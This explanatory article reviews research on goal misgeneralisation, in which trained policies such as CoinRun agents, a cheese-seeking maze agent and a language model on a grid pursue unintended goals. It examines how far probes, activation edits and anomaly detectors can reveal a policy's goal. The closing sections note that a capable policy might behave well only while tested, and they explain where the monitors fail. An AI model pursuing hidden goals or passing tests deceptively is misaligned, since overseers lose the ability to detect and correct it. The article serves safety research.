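An error probe is trained on labels that reflect the designer's task. If the task is to put a pot on the stove, a rollout is labeled "normal" when the pot ends up there and "failed" when it doesn't, regardless of the policy's goal. The probe's score therefore measures departure from the designer's task, which may reveal little about that goal.

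If the pot stood at the left end of the worktop in every training demonstration, the policy may have learned either to put the pot on the stove or to put whatever stands on the left on the stove. In the training kitchen, both goals lead to the same movements, so successful rollouts get the label "normal" either way. The table shows how a novelty detector and a classifier trained on labelled failures would probably respond in four cases.

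| Case | Example | Novelty detector | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goal, done well | The arm puts the pot on the stove in the training kitchen | no alarm | no alarm |
| Right goal, done badly | The gripper closes beside the handle | alarm only if the activations are unusual | alarm if it has learned from similar misses |
| Wrong goal, done well | A kettle now stands on the left, and the arm smoothly puts it on the stove | possible alarm, because the arrangement is new | alarm only if it has learned from similar mix-ups |
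| Harmless novelty | A new tablecloth covers the worktop, and the arm puts the pot on the stove | possible alarm | no alarm if it has learned to ignore such changes |

The novelty detector can't distinguish the kettle rollout from the tablecloth rollout, because both contain something new. The kettle and missed-handle rollouts both count as failures, so the classifier can't distinguish them either, even though they need different repairs. A robot that misses handles needs more practice in grasping, while one that goes for the left-hand object needs training data in which the pot's position varies.

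More detailed labels don't identify the policy's goal either. A failure labeled "wrong object" could come from a policy that misread the instruction, mistook a kettle for a pot, or always went left.

### A coin at the end of every level

Researchers call the kettle case goal misgeneralisation. The policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using game-playing policies trained by reinforcement learning.

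In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

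An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them by accident. The trained agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

A classifier trained on failures from the training levels would probably miss an agent that runs smoothly past the coin. On those levels, the agent fails only by dying or getting stuck, so the classifier would learn signs of clumsy play, which an agent running smoothly past the coin does not show.

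Langosco and colleagues also tested a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill using behaviour alone. In a small grid world, they compared how likely an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how likely it would be if it were following fixed reactions. An agent that reliably walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for another agent, which had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. A failure score would not distinguish the two agents, because neither reached the goal. However, the calculation needs a list of all the goals the agent might have, so it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

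### Telling the coin from the wall

Reading the agent's goal from its activations runs into an identification problem. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 training states from CoinRun and mirrors half the levels, so that the coin and the wall both lie to the right in 500 states and both to the left in the other 500. The researcher trains one probe to predict the coin's direction and another to predict the wall's. If c and w are the two lists of labels, then c = w, so for every possible probe

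loss(probe, c) = loss(probe, w)

If the coin and the wall are always in the same direction, a probe trained to predict the coin's direction has the same labels as one trained to predict the wall's. Training them from the same starting weights therefore produces identical probes, and both score perfectly if the direction is decodable. A researcher who trained only the coin probe might conclude that the network represents the coin's direction, although it may represent only the wall's.

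A researcher who adds a few test states that separate the two targets needs to report the results on those states separately, because the overall average can hide the probe's errors there. If the coin and the wall lie on opposite sides in 20 of 1,000 test states, a probe that reads only the wall's direction still predicts the coin's direction correctly in 98% of all states, even though it is wrong in all 20 of the separating ones.

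Even a probe that passes this stricter test shows only that the coin's position is available in the activations, and an agent would need that position whether it collected coins or avoided them. Finding out which target the agent heads for requires observing its behavior when the targets are in different places.

| Agent | Coin beside the wall | Coin on the left, wall on the right | Wall the agent can run through |
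|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the coin | runs right | runs left | runs to the coin |
| Heads for the wall | runs right | runs right | stops at the wall |
| Keeps moving right | runs right | runs right | runs through the wall |

Langosco and colleagues ran the test in the last column. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and ran through it every time. "Keep moving right" therefore describes the agent best. An agent that does this needs no target, so a researcher who probed for the target's position would have been looking for something that may not exist.

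The same experiment shows that an explicit estimate of value can be misleading too. The agent was trained with an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to it in a comparison of 950 images. Anyone who inferred the goal from the critic would have concluded that the agent heads for the wall, but the actor ran straight through it.

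### Goals that depend on chance and training history

A researcher may also probe for the wrong concept. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that its goal was "something yellow".

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze and offered a different explanation. A digital image stores separate red, green and blue values, and yellow combines red and green. Their agents had mostly learned to find the yellow line by using one of these colour channels. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went for the line. A probe for "yellow" could therefore score perfectly on the training mazes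 even if the agent responds to green.

The channel an agent used depended on chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Some preferred the green line and others the yellow gem. In a separate group of 512 agents, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A finding about one network's goal may therefore not hold after the developer retrains it.

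Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such preferences follow from an agent's training history. They trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, in one or two stages. For example, an agent might first learn to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

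To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for objects A, B and C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This consistency is surprising because no agent had been rewarded for choosing sensibly between two unfamiliar objects.

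Preferences from the first stage often remained after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a small model that doesn't use activations. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the object's value reaches a fixed total. The table applies a simplified version, with the total set to 4, to an agent that learns to reach a blue diamond and then a red diamond.

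| | Blue | Red | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the blue diamond | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After the red diamond | 2 | 1 | 3 |

At the start of the second stage, the red diamond is already worth 2 because of its shape. The second stage splits the missing 2 points between "red" and "diamond". The example reproduces three effects that Brown and Young observed in real agents: the value of "blue" persists, the repeated feature "diamond" gets stronger, and "red" gains less than it would have without the first stage. In this simplified version, the agent would prefer the blue diamond, worth 5, to the red diamond it learned to reach most recently, worth 4.

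In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, and it predicted the preferences of two-stage agents better than the alternatives they tested. But a version that ignored the order of the stages predicted them almost as well, so the model may not fully capture the effects of order.

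The main weakness is that each agent had only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this. Their argument is reasonable for patterns across all agents, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that an individual agent may deviate from those patterns.

### A maze network with a movable target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that researchers can find a goal inside a network. It examines an agent that Langosco's team trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

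In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple classifier using only three distances in the maze predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close.

Mini and colleagues then looked for activations that track the cheese's position in a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. They inspected the channels and found 11 that were most active where the cheese was. Replacing these channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the swap changed the move in only 11%.

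Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value could also redirect the agent without further training. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation.

But the edit did not work everywhere, and it worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. In mazes without cheese, the average probability of each step towards the chosen place was 0.65 after editing one channel and 0.70 after editing all 11. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.70 would complete a ten-step route without a detour only about 3% of the time. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

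These experiments show that the network uses the cheese's position, but they don't necessarily show that the edit changed its goal. The edit may have made the network register cheese where there was none, so an agent that was still seeking cheese would go to the wrong place. The edited agent sometimes ignored its new target, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, which fits this explanation.

Another of Mini and colleagues' interventions has the same ambiguity. They subtracted a vector, the difference between the activations with and without cheese, and the agent became less likely to go for the cheese. But they report that this often had the same effect as the network not perceiving the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the agent go for the cheese more often. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner did attract the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the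 agent away.

Mini and colleagues knew the two candidate goals, the cheese and the corner, before they examined the agent's activations, because its behaviour in new mazes had revealed them.

### Reading plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto marked targets and cannot pull them back, so it has to plan ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own route. Each probe had only 160 weights but did much better than the same kind of probe applied directly to the board. The predictions also improved when the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, as one would expect if it used the time to refine its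 plan.

Bush and colleagues then added the probes' weight vectors to the activations to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. They tested this on 200 levels for the agent's route and 200 for a box's route. The table gives the success rates, with vectors from untrained probes as a control.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
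| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes worked much better than the random ones, except for the box's route in layer 1, where the difference was smaller. The random probes' results varied a lot, with standard deviations of up to 38 points.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a similar Sokoban agent stores its plans in individual channels, which can be read without a probe. They classified 59 of 96 channels as holding the plan and could not interpret 21 others. Erasing the plan channels' memory of the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements changed its next move as intended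 in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for editing along a probe's direction. For boxes, the two methods had similar success rates of 86.3% and 82.5%.

Both studies show how the agent plans to solve a level, not what goal it pursues. Every level has the same goal, and Bush and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the agent still solved the level. A successful intervention therefore changed the agent's route but not its goal.

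A plan can also mislead about the goal, because a means can become a goal of its own. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce during training. When they were plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half. Decoding "go to the key next" would not have shown whether the agent was pursuing the key for its own sake or to open a chest.

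### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that had to reach a goal square on a grid. The model received the whole grid as text. A probe with one hidden layer identified what was on each square with up to 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. On average, the probe with the hidden layer placed the goal less than two squares from its true position.

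A probe of this kind can help distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. Arghal and colleagues used the decoded squares to map the grid as the model apparently represented it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction towards the goal. Some of these matches must be accidental, however, because with only four possible moves, a wrong one will sometimes fit an inaccurate map.

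In the same study, Arghal and colleagues put a useless key on some of the grids. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. The researchers suggest the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. The probe's "goal" label refers to the square named in the prompt, so even decoding that square perfectly would not reveal the key's influence.

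Arghal and colleagues also could not steer the model at the positions where they had trained their probes. Editing a single layer there had no effect. The model's choice of moves changed only when they edited all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before its answer.

A network can represent goals that are not its own. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a network learned to predict recorded goal-directed behaviour. Linear probes decoded the subgoals behind the recordings with about 50% accuracy from the middle layers, up from 30% in earlier ones. Representing these subgoals would help the network predict the next action even if it pursued no goal itself.

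### Comparing with a demonstration

Comparing the rollout with demonstrations, as PrObe does, can reveal a wrong target, such as the mug in the wrong bowl. But demonstrations help only if they distinguish between the possible goals. If the correct bowl is on the left in every demonstration, the demonstrations fit "use this bowl" and "use the left bowl" equally well. PrObe also takes its summary of the demonstrations from the policy it monitors, so if the policy has condensed them into "use the left bowl", the detector may repeat the mistake. A separate network could summarise the demonstrations, though it might make the same mistake if it learned from the same data.

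### Detecting familiar outputs with unfamiliar causes

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for cases where a network produces an ordinary-looking output in an unusual way. This could matter for a policy with two goals, because its movements may look the same whichever goal it is pursuing.

The research group EleutherAI tested the idea on language models. They trained a model to answer questions correctly if the prompt began with a name from an "Alice" group and to follow an unreliable rule if it began with a name from a "Bob" group. The detector learned from easy questions with Alice names what normal activations look like. It then had to recognise the Bob cases on hard questions with new names. The table gives the average AUROC of the two best methods.

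| Score | All questions | Both rules give the same answer | The rules give different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The middle column is the most relevant because someone who saw only the answers could not have told which rule the model was using. The second method needs a whole batch of unlabelled test cases, so it can't flag the first suspicious one. The averages also hide large differences between question sets. The Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988 on seven of the ten sets but did badly on the other three.

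These results don't transfer easily to a policy that learned the wrong goal from the start. The detector needs examples produced by the intended mechanism, and EleutherAI had them because they built both rules into the model themselves. A robot that always goes for the left-hand object followed that rule in its successful training rollouts too. When it later picks up the kettle, it is using the same mechanism, so the detector has no basis for flagging the error.

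The method is more promising for a policy that switches between goals, like the maze agent. A researcher could collect normal examples from mazes where the agent left the route to the corner to get the cheese. The detector might then show which goal the agent is pursuing in mazes where the cheese and the corner lie in the same direction. But this again requires states where the two goals lead to different actions, at least for training the detector.

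Developers can also try to prevent goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training methods that concentrate on the environments where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve. In grid worlds, these methods led to less goal misgeneralisation than training on randomly varied environments. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses a decision tree as the policy, so a person can read its rules and look for the wrong goal. That may work for a small grid world, but a tree that processes camera images would be much harder to read.

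### Policies without a single goal

Several of these results suggest that a policy does not always have a single goal for a probe to find. Mini and colleagues conclude that their maze agent pursues several goals depending on the context and represents them redundantly in many places. In CoinRun, the actor and the critic favoured different goals. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents moved competently but had no clear preference between the two objects. An agent that just keeps moving right may have no internal representation of a destination.

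The objection is a serious problem for finding a single activation that reveals a policy's goal, but less of a problem for predicting behaviour. Brown and Young's scores predict which of two objects an agent will choose without assuming that the scores exist anywhere in the network. Langosco and colleagues likewise define an agent's goal by what its behaviour appears to optimise. A developer who wants to know whether a robot will pick up the kettle can use such a description even if the robot's "goal" is a collection of habits.

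Behaviour alone may not reveal a policy's goal either. According to Arghal and colleagues, experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent always acts optimally, sees its whole environment and generalises perfectly, and if the experimenter can design its environments. Real policies don't meet these conditions. A policy may fail to reach its goal because it lacks skill, and a sufficiently capable one might behave well during a test because that serves some other goal. Activations could help in both cases, but only if researchers already know which ones matter.

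### The evidence each claim needs

Claims about a policy's goal differ in strength, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The policy is departing from the designer's task | Correct error labels, tests on new tasks, and controls for time, task and image changes |
| The activations contain the coin's position | Accurate decoding in states where the coin and the alternatives lie apart |
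| The policy uses that position | Edits that change its behaviour as predicted, while random edits of the same size do not |
| The policy heads for the coin and not the wall in the situations tested | Competent behaviour in states that separate the coin from each plausible alternative |
| A particular part of the network determines which target the policy heads for | Edits that change the target but leave the network's record of every object's position intact |
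| The policy will head for the coin in untested situations | Successful predictions in many new kinds of situation, which still fall short of proof |

The error probes for robots support at most the first claim. Ahmed and colleagues' edits to OpenVLA meet the standard of the third claim for arm movements, and Mini and colleagues' edits meet it for the position of the cheese. Behaviour alone can establish the fourth claim, as the experiment with the permeable wall did for "keep moving right".

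The maze, Sokoban and grid experiments do not establish the fifth claim, because none shows that an edit changed the target without also changing the network's representation of the scene. A suitable test for a kitchen robot would put a pot and a kettle on the worktop and edit the part of the network suspected of encoding the target. The arm should then switch from one object to the other, while separate probes still decode both positions correctly. The experimenter would have to repeat the test with the objects in different places to rule out the possibility that the edit only changed "go left" to "go right".
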